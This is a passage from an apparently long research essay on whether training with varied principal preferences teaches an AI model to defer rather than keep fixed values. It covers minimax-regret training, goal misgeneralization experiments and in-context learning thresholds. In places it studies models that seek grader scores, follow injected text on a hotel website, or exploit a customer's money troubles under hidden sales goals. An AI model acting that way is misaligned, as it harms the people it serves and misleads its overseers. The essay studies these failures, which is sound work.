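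Dierking and colleagues propose a separate remedy for one-sided defaults: penalising a model when the mix of views in its responses departs from a chosen target. In two preliminary runs, the mix moved closer to the target on one dimension while the model learned to favour a rewarded pole on another. The penalty controls how often the model expresses each view when nobody has stated a preference, but it doesn't teach the model to match a view to the person who holds it.

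### Acting on a description and serving the person behind it

After the recognition exercises, Llama-3.1 had a strong default but could still act on the opposite value when told to. A model can therefore have the ability to act on a described value regardless of its own leanings. Deference requires both this ability and a motive to serve the person who holds the value.

A model that responds well to a description of values that was absent from its training can't be retrieving a response stored for that description, so it must have some way of turning the text into suitable behaviour. It might still be combining values it learned in training, and how many values training must include for this to work is a separate question.

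It is harder to test why a model follows stated values than whether it does. In ordinary value-conditioned training, the description in the input, the principal's preferences and the grader's standard always agree, so a model can earn full reward by aiming at any of them. A new description changes all three together, so the model's response to it doesn't show which one the model is aiming at.

Suppose a travel assistant works for Anna. The table shows what it would do in three situations, depending on its aim.

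| The assistant's aim | Anna describes a value that is new to the assistant | A hotel's website contains the text "Anna prefers luxury suites", which is false | Anna wants an open plan, but the grader rewards fixed ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enact whatever description it reads | Follows it | Books a suite | Leaves the plan open |
| Serve Anna | Follows it | Ignores the text | Leaves the plan open |
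| Earn a high score | Follows it | Does whatever the grader rewards | Fixes the plan |

Only the last two columns separate the aims. Trainers could build distinguishing episodes of the middle kind by adding descriptions from people other than the principal and rewarding the model for disregarding them. An existing method, *instruction hierarchy*, similarly trains models to ignore instructions from less privileged sources. Zhang and colleagues consider it a complement to their own method and found that it does not replace training on the rules. GPT-4o mini, which they believe had this training, scored 0.28 under familiar safety rules and 0.38 after they fine-tuned it to follow such rules. A model that respects the hierarchy may also have learned only where in the input to look for instructions, without caring about the person who wrote them.

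Because a malicious user could supply harmful rules, Zhang and colleagues recommend that the provider review each set of rules and give ordinary users access only to a version with approved rules already in place. This approach doesn't rely on the model to judge whom it should serve. Steerability can also work against the person in the conversation. Jiang and colleagues gave models hidden sales goals, and the models were following those instructions when they used a customer's money troubles to push a worse option. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that a value profile could help someone write messages designed to persuade that particular person.

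Failures to follow a description are also ambiguous, since an assistant willing to follow it may not be able to tell which answer fits. Cases where the model identifies the right answer but gives the other one are more informative. Dierking and colleagues consider these cases consistent with a refusal to defer, though a habit learned from one-sided training could also produce them.

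## How often preferences must differ during training

A trainer has to decide what share of training episodes, α, are distinguishing episodes. This share depends on which wrong goal the trainer wants to rule out. In the example with items A and B, the principal asks for B in 10 of 100 episodes, so α is 10% for telling deference apart from fixed values for A, but zero for telling it apart from the stored set {A, B}.

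A trainer who invents the principals can make α large. With four equally common goals, an assistant whose fixed values favor one of them is wrong in 75% of episodes. Rare distinguishing episodes are a problem mainly when training follows real use, where most people usually want the same thing, or when the trainer hasn't anticipated the wrong goal the system might learn.

### What a rare error costs

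If a system with fixed values loses an average reward of c in each distinguishing episode, its average loss per episode over all of training is αc.

Training rarely reaches the best possible average. If it stops anywhere within ε of the best, it can leave the fixed values in place whenever

αc ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.02 and c = 1, a model could still have fixed values for A after training if the principal asks for B in 2% of episodes or fewer.

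A deferential system makes mistakes too. Suppose it misreads 2% of requests and delivers the wrong item. Its average reward is 0.98, while a system that always delivers A averages 1 − α. If α is 1%, the system with fixed values averages 0.99, so training favours it. For training to favour deference in this example, α, the share of distinguishing episodes, has to be greater than the deferential system's 2% error rate.

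Raising α does little if each error loses little reward. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and widened the region from size 1 to size 16. Wider regions helped, but the mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, probably because a mouse heading for the corner of a small region ends up close to the cheese anyway and loses little reward. A principal whose wishes change often but only slightly would create the same difficulty.

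In the CoinRun experiment, where an agent that ran past the coin got no reward, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels prevented most of the failures. Larger shares helped further, but the experiment included no share between zero and 2%.

### Average reward and worst-case regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove two theorems about training in which cases that distinguish two goals are rare. A *level* is one set-up of the environment, such as a maze with the cheese in a given place, and the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1. The system should learn a true goal, but a *proxy goal* recommends much the same behaviour in most training levels. A level is *distinguishing*, with constant C, if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible reward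 under the true goal. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment.

Write V_train(π) and V_deploy(π) for the average true reward of policy π in training and in deployment. The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which tries to maximise V_train. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment and satisfies both

V_train(π) ≥ max V_train − ε

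V_deploy(π) < max V_deploy − βC.

Training that accepts any policy within ε of the best average could therefore produce this one. The proof sets c = 1, the largest possible loss, in the calculation above, which shows that the policy loses at most α in training.

The theorem shows that the wrong goal can survive training, but not that it will, because it doesn't determine which acceptable policy training produces. An α above ε doesn't guarantee safety either. If α is 10% and ε is 2%, a policy that serves the wrong goal in a fifth of the distinguishing levels is still acceptable.

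The second theorem replaces average reward with *regret*, which is the best reward that any policy could get in a level x minus the reward that π gets there:

G(π, x) = max_π′ V(π′, x) − V(π, x).

*Minimax regret* training searches for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all levels. The table applies this to A and B.

| System | Regret when the principal wants A | Regret when the principal wants B | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
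|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values for A | 0 | 1 | α | 1 |
| Deference without mistakes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deference that misreads 2% of requests | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

When α is 1%, fixed values have lower average regret than deference with occasional mistakes. But deference has much lower worst-case regret, however rare the requests for B are.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret satisfies

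V_deploy(π) ≥ max V_deploy − ε

for every mixture of levels that deployment might bring. A policy that can see which level it is in could act perfectly in each one, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore at most ε on average over any mixture of levels.

Minimising regret is different from maximising the lowest reward. If a principal wants an item that doesn't exist, every policy gets zero reward, so training to maximise the lowest reward would concentrate on this case. Regret-based training gives it no weight, because no policy could have done better and the regret is therefore zero. When the researchers selected mazes for low reward instead of high regret, the mouse couldn't reach the cheese in around 80% of the selected mazes in most runs, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes. The agents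 failed to learn even the ordinary mazes.

### How an adversary finds rare cases

In practice, regret-based methods rely on an *adversary*, a program that picks training levels in which the agent has high regret. The simpler of the two methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested alternates between searching and training:

1. Draw new levels at random from the training distribution and let the current agent attempt them.
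2. Estimate the agent's regret in each level, and keep the levels with the highest estimates in a store of 4,096.
3. Train the agent on levels from the store and update their estimates.

An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is somewhere else. Such a level might turn up only once in a thousand draws, but the adversary can repeat it until the agent learns to reach the cheese and its regret falls. The second method also makes altered copies of stored levels, for example by removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting position, so one rare level can produce many more.

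The researchers compared both methods with random sampling in three maze tasks, with α between 0.001% and 10%. In the third task, the mouse earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Collecting every key makes sense when keys are scarce but wastes time when they are plentiful.

| Task | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed with random sampling | Regret-based methods |
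|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | About 10% | All succeeded at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% | Most succeeded below 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% | Succeeded at lower shares with exact regret, but not with estimated regret |

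When random sampling failed, the agents still did well in ordinary levels. In distinguishing levels, they went competently to the corner or the dish, or collected too many keys, so they had learned the skill but the wrong goal. The copying method with exact regret did well in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to one in 100,000.

Calculating exact regret requires the best possible reward, which the researchers obtained with a program that solved each maze. Such a program won't exist for most real tasks, so the researchers also tried estimating regret from the highest reward the agent had ever achieved in each maze instead.

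This estimate worked poorly for keys and chests. When chests are scarce, an agent rarely gets a high reward by chance, so the estimated regret can be low even if the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. The adversary failed to favour levels that distinguish the goals, and the copying method did worse than random sampling. Researchers are still working on better estimates, as in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

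A trainer of assistants would face a similar problem when a principal wants something unusual and difficult. If the assistant has never done the task well, the trainer can't easily tell whether it is pursuing the wrong goal or doing as well as anyone could.

Regret-based training also takes longer. A run on either cheese task took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for random sampling, because the adversary has to try out levels without training on them.

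### Why the threshold moves

The length of training matters, since more training should reduce ε. In the dish task with α at 0.1%, random sampling gradually stopped failing when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower values of α, even 1.5 billion steps of random sampling did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

The threshold also depends on how easily the agent can learn the proxy. In the main dish experiment, the agent's input contained six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. With a single copy of each, random sampling worked fairly well even at small shares. Extra copies of the dish's position made random sampling much more likely to produce agents that went for the dish, but had little effect on the regret-based methods. By analogy, training may need more exceptions if the principal's usual preference is especially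 easy to learn.

The order of training can also matter. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of one shape and colour, then trained most of them to reach a different one. When later offered pairs of objects, the agents still preferred features of the first goal, even if the second goal had none of them. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued the second goal's new feature much less.

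In these experiments, the second stage contained only the new object, so agents lost no reward by still valuing the old one. Changing the principal's preference halfway through training may therefore leave agents still valuing the earlier option, unless some later episodes include both options and penalise choosing the old one.

High reward in rare training episodes can also be misleading, because a network may memorise them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that image classifiers often got every rare counterexample right in training but did poorly on new ones. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces such memorisation to a small set of neurons. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, in a simplified learning problem,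 the shortcut comes to dominate, and that accuracy on the rare cases tends to zero in an extreme case where their share shrinks to zero. An adversary that repeats a few stored episodes could also encourage memorisation. The trainer should therefore test the agent on new distinguishing episodes.

### When training contains none

If α is zero, even exact knowledge of regret can't distinguish deference from fixed values. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training may then produce a capable agent with the wrong goal, so the trainer has to add information from another source.

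One option is to create the missing episodes. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' main experiments, the copying method could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When they let it move the cheese anywhere, it succeeded even with α at zero.

Another option is to ask a person which goal is intended. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the CoinRun experiment with no randomly placed coins in training. In the test, the agent got the coin in 59% of levels, compared with 56% for a simple program that kept moving right and sometimes hit the coin by accident. They then used a proprietary algorithm to compare the training levels with 50 new levels that gave no reward. It produced two candidate goals, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end, and a person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen goal, the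 agent got the coin in 72% of levels.

One answer thus removed the need for episodes that distinguish the candidate goals, but only because the right goal was among them. With language models, the trainer can also describe the intended rule in words. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) uses such a description as an extra training signal when the examples fit several rules.

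### From moved objects to different principals

The maze and CoinRun studies moved objects or changed how many there were, but did not vary principals. The mouse's true goal was always the cheese or the chests, and no one asked it for anything else. The thresholds of 1%, 2% and 10% therefore do not estimate how often preferences must differ to teach deference.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, come closer by varying the preferences themselves. They trained a language model on prompts that began with weights, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". When asked which animals to hunt for fun, the model listed some if all the weight was on helpfulness and refused if it was all on harmlessness.

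Of three fixed ways of sampling the weights, sampling mostly balanced weights worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness. An adversary that kept shifting towards the weights on which the model did worst matched or beat all three on both pairs. But it selected for low reward rather than high regret, so it could in principle keep choosing preferences that no response satisfies well.

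The preferences that need more training can also change as the model learns. In *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026) developed a sampler that favours data sources with high recent losses and gives a bonus to sources it hasn't used lately. In their experiments, the worst source changed on average 20 to 41 times per 1,000 steps, depending on the kind of training. With one source per principal, such a sampler could find principals whom the model serves badly, but the trainer would have to define the sources in advance. Because the sampler tracks losses, it may also favour principals who are simply hard to serve.

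Applying the regret theorem to deference means treating each combination of a situation and a principal's preferences as a level. The trainer must be able to create the rare combinations, and the guarantee covers only preferences within the chosen range. How many preferences that range needs is a separate question from how often they differ. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) similarly warns that low regret over one set of available policies doesn't show that a system has learned the underlying preferences accurately.

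The reward also has to be correct in the rare cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this but acknowledge that it may not hold in practice. Suppose that in one episode out of 1,000 the principal asks for B but the grader rewards A by mistake. Under random sampling, this lowers a deferential system's average reward by only 0.001. But the system's regret in that episode, measured by the grader's score, is 1, so an adversary would find the episode and repeat it. If anything in the episode reveals the mistake, repeating it rewards score-seeking.

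An adversary could encourage manipulation in the same way. In the earlier example, where persuasion earned 9 and honest delivery earned 4, the honest policy has a regret of 5, so the adversary would select more principals who can be persuaded.

The proof also assumes that the system can see which level it is in, but many assistants have to infer what their principal wants. If an assistant must choose between A and B before the principal gives any sign, no policy can guarantee a regret below ½. Once training reaches that limit, it no longer rewards reducing smaller regrets elsewhere, even with principals who state their wishes clearly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the guarantee can weaken by as much as this difference, and suggest a refinement that would keep reducing the smaller regrets.

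Finally, only the principal's own words and behaviour should indicate the preference. If the principal always asks for B in the evening and A at other times, a system can have zero regret in every training episode by using only the time of day. An adversary can't expose this rule unless it can create a request that breaks the pattern, such as one for B in the morning. The trainer can avoid the problem by choosing the preference at random, independently of everything in the episode except the principal's words and behaviour.

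## Whether variety teaches a general rule or a larger stored set

The trainer has to decide how many different preferences to include, as well as how often they differ. An assistant trained with two preferences can store both, and it could also store 20 or 2,000. But each new preference adds to the stored set, and at some point a single rule that works for every principal may become easier to learn, such as working out what the current principal wants and acting on it.

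Researchers have measured this change most clearly in a simpler problem, where a network predicts numbers. The networks are *transformers*, the kind behind today's language models. A trained transformer can often pick up a pattern from examples in its input and apply it to a new case without any change to its parameters, which is called *in-context learning*.

### Two ways to predict a rating

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers to estimate a hidden formula from examples. They did not present their tasks as preferences, but hotel ratings make a convenient illustration. Suppose a principal judges hotels on eight features, such as price and quiet. The principal's preferences are a vector w of eight weights, positive for features they like and negative for features they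 dislike. Each hotel is a vector x of eight numbers, and its rating is

y = w · x + noise.

The transformer reads a series of 16 hotels and predicts each rating from the ones before it. It never sees w.

Before training, the researchers drew M such vectors from a normal distribution centred on zero. Every training series used one of these M vectors, with new hotels and new noise. M, which the researchers call the *task diversity*, therefore corresponds to the number of principals. To test the transformer, they drew new vectors from the same distribution.

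They compared the transformer with two formulas. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call these two kinds of formula the memorising predictor and the generalising predictor.

The *memorising predictor* stores all M training vectors. It checks how well each one fits the ratings so far and takes a weighted average:

ŵ = Σ_i p_i w_i, with p_i proportional to exp(−Σ_j (y_j − w_i · x_j)² / 2σ²),

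where σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. This is a stored set with the best possible rule for choosing from it, and no other predictor does better on the training principals.

The *generalising predictor* stores no principals. It uses ridge regression, which calculates the weights from the ratings themselves:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X lists the hotels, y lists their ratings and I is the identity matrix. The σ²I term pulls the estimate towards zero, but matters less as ratings accumulate. No other predictor does better on new principals from the same distribution.

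To see how the two predictors differ, suppose every hotel has a single feature, x = 1, and training included two principals, one with w = 1 and one with w = −1. The table shows each predictor's estimate of w, leaving out noise in the ratings.

| Principal | Ratings seen | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| From training, w = 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| From training, w = 1 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
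| New, w = 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| New, w = 2 | 16 | 1.00 | 1.97 |

The new principal rates the first hotel 2. The memorising predictor then gives the stored value 1 a weight proportional to exp(−2) and the stored value −1 a weight proportional to exp(−18), so its estimate is almost exactly 1. Further ratings move this wrong estimate even closer to 1, whereas the generalising predictor's estimate gets closer to 2.

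With the training principal, the memorising predictor is right after a single rating and the generalising predictor is not. This is worse for deference than the earlier example with items A and B, where the principal announced the item and so the pointer and the stored set earned the same reward. When an assistant has to infer what its principal wants, knowing the possible answers in advance helps, so training on a fixed group of principals rewards the stored set more than the pointer.

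### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues nevertheless found that transformers trained on enough tasks learned the general rule. With up to about 64 training vectors, their main model behaved like the memorising predictor, doing very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more vectors, it moved towards ridge regression and did much better than the memorising predictor on new tasks, though its error on the training tasks was slightly higher than it could have been.

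The researchers then doubled and quadrupled the amount of training data without adding new vectors, so the transformer saw each vector more often. Below the *task-diversity threshold*, which lay between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768) vectors, the extra data strengthened memorisation. Above it, the extra data instead brought the transformer closer to ridge regression on both old and new tasks.

The researchers checked whether the transformer had just stored its training vectors too imprecisely to tell them apart. They gave the memorising predictor a blurred version of each stored vector, using the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still did better. The researchers also tested the transformer on vectors halfway between two training vectors. With 2⁵ training vectors it did no better on these than the memorising predictor, but with 2¹⁵ it matched ridge regression.

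The threshold rose with the number of features, from roughly 2¹⁴ at eight features to 2¹⁵ at 16 and 2¹⁶ at 32. This is encouraging, because the threshold only doubled each time the number of features doubled, while the range of possible vectors grows exponentially. Similarly, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived mathematically that the number of tasks at which a simplified transformer switches from memorising to generalising grows in proportion to the number of features.

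Larger models needed more variety, up to a point. A small four-layer transformer had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹². Adding layers or widening it raised the threshold, but widening the main eight-layer model did not change it. Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

### Speed, simplicity and capacity

Training can find a general rule even when a stored set earns more reward. One obvious explanation is that the network runs out of room to store more tasks. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, tested this with a small transformer. They gave it a series of labelled items, followed by a repeat of one of them, and trained it to give the repeated item's label. The transformer could either look up the label earlier in the series, which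 works for any item, or memorise the labels of all K training items.

The network switched from memorising to looking up at around 10,000 items. The part that memorises could store as many as 50,000, so the switch was caused by speed rather than capacity. Memorising time grew roughly as K^0.7, where K is the number of items, so doubling K made it about 1.6 times as long. The time needed to learn to look up labels did not depend on K in this way. Whichever solution the network learned first removed most of the errors, which left little training signal for learning the other.

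Chance affects whether a model near the threshold learns the general solution. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 copies of the transformer on close to 9,700 items, each from a different random starting point. Most either learned the general solution fairly early or did not learn it at all. Two developers could therefore train assistants on the same principals and get different kinds of system.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the change by a trade-off between fit and complexity. They treat training as if it gradually collected evidence for one predictor over the other:

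log odds of memorising over generalising = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC.

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's error is on the training tasks. ΔC is how much more complex that predictor is, estimated by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. The constants α and γ, and a third that adjusts the complexity, come from fitting the formula to the transformers' behaviour.

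Under this formula, the simpler predictor has the advantage early in training, when N is small. The memorising predictor needs an entry for every task, so it gets more complex as tasks are added, while ridge regression does not. With many tasks, the general rule can therefore keep its advantage for a long time. The formula predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly across three kinds of problem, including regression. Wider networks memorised more, as though complexity were penalised less.

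The explanations based on speed and capacity can both be right. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of symbols in which each symbol depended on the one before it. Each sequence followed one of K sets of probabilities. They found two thresholds:

- Below about 94 sets, the transformer memorised before it could learn the general rule, which was to count how often each symbol had followed each other symbol in the current sequence.
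- Between about 94 and 7,000 sets, it learned the general rule first but would eventually memorise if training went on long enough.
- Above about 7,000, an estimate that they extrapolated from smaller numbers of sets, it would keep the general rule because it could no longer store and retrieve the sets reliably.

The lower threshold depends on learning speed and the upper one on capacity. To confirm the role of speed, the researchers slowed the learning of the general rule, which roughly doubled the lower threshold. When they instead gave the network a label for the set behind each sequence, memorising got easier and the lower threshold rose about tenfold. This suggests that if every training episode includes a name or account number that identifies the principal, an assistant may need to be trained on many more principals before it learns a general rule instead of memorising.

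| Study | What varied in training | General solution | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues | Hidden weights | Ridge regression | 16,384 to 32,768 (2,048 to 4,096 for the small model) |
| Nguyen and Reddy | Items with labels | Looking up the label | About 10,000 |
| Gibson and colleagues | Sets of probabilities | Counting | About 94 at first, about 7,000 for it to last |

A trainer can't use these numbers to decide how many principals to include, because they vary with the problem, the network and the length of training. A language model also starts with much knowledge about people, whereas these transformers were trained from scratch. Raventós and colleagues add that it is unclear how to count the tasks in ordinary text. Still, it would be surprising if an assistant trained from scratch on two kinds of fruit, or four targets, had learned a general rule about its principal.

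A trainer could look for the threshold by, for example, training for longer on the same principals and testing the assistant on held-out preferences. If the results get worse, training is moving the assistant towards a stored set of preferences. If they improve, training is more likely to be strengthening a general rule.

### Why a general solution can fade

Gibson and colleagues' middle range is the most troubling for deference, because an assistant could pass a test with held-out preferences and lose that ability later in training. This could happen because, as long as training returns to the same principals, the assistant can still gain some reward by memorising them. In the tiny example, the memorising predictor gets the answer right for a training principal after one rating, and ridge regression doesn't.

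Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, worked out how much data each solution needs. They generated documents from a fixed number of topics, each with its own word frequencies. A transformer can predict the next word by counting the words so far, which works for any topic, or by recognising which of the training topics it is reading. The data needed to learn to count depends on the size of the vocabulary but not on the number of topics. Learning the topics themselves takes many more words than

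number of topics × size of vocabulary.

Doubling the number of topics therefore doubles the data needed to memorise them, but leaves the general solution as easy to learn as before. In one experiment, with 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32 words, the product is 16,384. The transformer's error on new topics fell at first and later rose, while its error on the training topics kept falling.

The training reward would not have revealed this change. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports the same pattern in a simplified model. Training error always fell, but with few tasks, the error on new tasks rose as training went on. A trainer who wants to catch the change has to test on held-out preferences throughout training. In the small transformer that Raventós and colleagues trained, the best stopping time came later with more tasks. Below the threshold, it grew roughly as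 M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks allowed a little less than twice as much training.

Researchers disagree about whether a general solution lasts indefinitely above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues trained their small model for four times as long and found that the threshold did not move. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that distance from the memorising predictor matters as well as distance from ridge regression. In their own regression experiments with many tasks, the transformer kept getting closer to ridge regression but approached the memorising predictor even faster. They think it would probably switch to memorising eventually, though this might take a very long time. If the two predictors give nearly the same answers on the training tasks, the time could approach infinity.

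Cagnetta and Christensen argue that, given unlimited data and training time, a sufficiently expressive and well-optimised network must eventually switch to the specialised solution, because that solution has the lowest error on the training topics. Gibson and colleagues' upper threshold is compatible with this, since a network that can't store all the tasks isn't expressive enough to make the switch. But a developer can't count on a large model lacking the capacity to store its training tasks.

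A better remedy is to keep adding new principals. If every episode has a new principal who never returns, the assistant has no fixed list to memorise, and the general rule earns the most reward. Simulated principals make this possible, as long as the program that generates them doesn't keep producing variations on a few types. This is much harder with real people, because the same users come back and a good assistant should remember them.

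### Principals unlike those in training

The new tasks in these experiments came from the same distribution as the training tasks. A new hotel guest had different weights, but they were about as large as those of earlier guests and just as likely to be positive as negative. An assistant, however, might meet people whose values differ systematically from those of every principal in its training.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this with regression in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* They gave all the vectors the same length and took the training vectors only from within a certain angle of one central direction. In the hotel example, a vector at 180° from the centre represents a guest whose tastes are exactly opposite to the central guest's.

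When the angle was small, the transformer did well with new vectors inside the training region and poorly with those outside it. From about 120° upwards, or 135° when the ratings were noisy, it did almost equally well in every direction. The researchers also varied the number of vectors from 4 to 2,048. With too few, the transformer failed on new vectors even inside the training region. With many vectors from a narrow range, it handled new ones only within that range. It needed many vectors from a wide range to handle the rest.

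A trainer could therefore include thousands of principals and still get an assistant that serves only people like them. A thousand guests who all care about price, to slightly different degrees, would teach the assistant very little about what people can want.

The region left out of training was also smaller than the angles suggest. A training region that extends 120° from the centre includes three-quarters of all directions in three dimensions and about 94% in ten dimensions, which Goddard and colleagues used in most of their experiments. The transformers that generalised everywhere had already trained on most kinds of guest, including some who disagreed strongly with the central one.

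*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) calculates how a simplified transformer's errors depend on the match between training and test tasks. More training tasks reduce the error when new tasks vary in the same ways as the training tasks, but can increase it when new tasks vary mainly in ways that were rare in training. For example, if the training guests differ greatly in how much they care about price but hardly at all in how much they care about wheelchair access, adding more guests like them could make predictions worse for someone who cares mostly about access.

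They also found that when training includes few tasks, concentrating them on the directions that matter most can give better results than matching the expected mix of test tasks. This advantage shrinks as the number of training tasks grows.

### The pointer as the limit of a broad prior

Ridge regression also has assumptions about guests built into it, even though it looks like a pointer because it estimates what the current guest wants without using a list. Both ridge regression and the memorising predictor follow from Bayes' rule, which combines evidence with a *prior*, the probability given to each possibility before any evidence arrives. The memorising predictor's prior gives equal probability to the M training vectors and none to anything else. The prior behind ridge regression is a normal distribution, which gives some probability to every possible vector.

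As the number of training vectors, M, grows without limit, the vectors fill in the normal distribution and the memorising predictor becomes ridge regression. A stored set that contains every possible entry therefore produces the same behaviour as the general rule. A stored set of values may be related to a pointer to the principal's preferences in the same way. Raventós and colleagues call the general solution "non-Bayesian" in their paper's title because it does not fit the prior given by the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues object that it is Bayesian with respect to the wider distribution from which those tasks came.

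A broad prior lets a predictor learn preferences far outside the usual range. Suppose a guest in the one-feature example has w = 10. Ridge regression estimates 8 after one rating and 9.85 after 16. The memorising predictor, with stored values 1 and −1, still estimates 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' ideal assistant also cannot learn a preference outside its starting set.

But ridge regression also gives zero probability to many possible guests, because it assumes that each feature adds to or subtracts from the rating by itself. Suppose a guest likes hotels where two features are both high or both low, and dislikes the rest, so that the rating is x₁ × x₂. With features distributed as in these experiments, the best formula of the form w · x has weights of zero, so as ratings accumulate, ridge regression gets closer to predicting that this guest is indifferent to every hotel. A rule can therefore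 generalize across all the preferences it can represent and still fail for someone whose preferences have a different form.

This suggests that a pointer is reliable only for values that its prior covers. For an assistant, the prior includes what it treats as a possible preference. An assistant trained on thousands of personal tastes might treat a religious prohibition as a strong dislike, and offer a discount to make up for breaking it.

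The comparison has limits, because trained transformers don't follow their training prior exactly. An ideal Bayesian predictor whose prior matched Goddard and colleagues' training region could never choose a vector outside it, but their transformers did, and even those trained within 45° of the centre had some success beyond their region. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that, for tasks with a particular geometric structure, diverse training can lead to generalisation in regions that had zero probability in training. It also reports similar results in experiments with transformers such as GPT-2.

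This extra reach is real but hard to rely on. Goddard and colleagues cite other studies in which transformers failed on vectors at right angles to all the training vectors, and largely failed when the relationship between inputs and labels changed. In their own experiments, the training regions left out part of the range of possible weights, but the ratings always depended on the features in the same way. A new kind of value could be more like a change in how the ratings depend on the features.

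Gibson and colleagues also traced how their transformers worked and found that the two solutions used different mechanisms. The general solution matched the current symbol to its earlier appearances and used what had followed them to make its prediction. The memorising solution condensed the whole sequence into an internal summary that identified the training set behind it. When the researchers inserted the summary from one sequence while the network processed another, the network predicted according to the first sequence's probabilities.

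So a network that has learned the general rule need not contain an enormous list, even if such a list would give the same answers. But the researchers also found that the second kind of mechanism can generalise if the training data are diverse enough and the internal summary is large enough. We therefore can't tell from good results on new tasks which mechanism produced them. Good results with held-out preferences would leave a similar question open for an assistant, and answering it would require looking inside the network.

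### Predicting a preference and serving it

The transformers in the regression experiments learned to predict, and a network can predict a guest's ratings perfectly without having any goal of helping the guest enjoy the hotel. In Hubinger and colleagues' account, a pointer requires both a model of the objective and a goal that refers to that model. The experiments provide evidence only about the model. Still, if variety in training helps an assistant work out what unfamiliar principals want, it removes one obstacle to deference.

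The argument from simplicity might also apply to goals. A system with a separate motive for each of 10,000 principals needs 10,000 entries and a way to choose among them, while a system that aims to give the current principal what they want needs only one. Hubinger and colleagues also expected a pointer to be compact. The regression results partly support their reasoning, because the transformers learned the shorter solution even though the longer one would have received slightly more reward.

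One reason to doubt that this carries over is that a language model has already learned about a great many human values before anyone trains it as an assistant. In regression, a stored set is hard to learn because the model must learn every vector from scratch. In a language model, a motive for each value might need only a short reference to something the model already knows, which would make a large stored set much easier to learn.

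Simplicity also doesn't favour deference over score-seeking. "Do whatever earns the highest score" is about as short a rule as "do what the principal wants", so evidence that training has produced a general rule is not yet evidence that the rule is deference.

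## What varied preferences leave undecided

Suppose an assistant follows a general rule, rather than a stored set of preferences, and serves every principal in its training well, along with new ones whose preferences the developers held out. It may still not be deferential. It could have adopted the values all those principals shared as its own. It could be following something that usually correlates with a principal's preferences, such as the latest message, or responding to superficial features of requests. It could also be serving them only to earn a high score or to protect some other goal.

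### Values that every principal shares

Take a shopping assistant that trains with 10,000 principals. They want different items, but all of them like to pay less. Split each principal's preferences θ into a part ψ that varies, here the item, and a part κ that is the same for everyone, here the attitude to price. Write κ0 for the attitude they share, and compare two assistants:

- Assistant D maximises the expected value of u(o, ψ, κ), taking both parts from the current principal.
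- Assistant M maximises the expected value of u(o, ψ, κ0). It takes ψ from the current principal but holds the liking for low prices as a fixed value.

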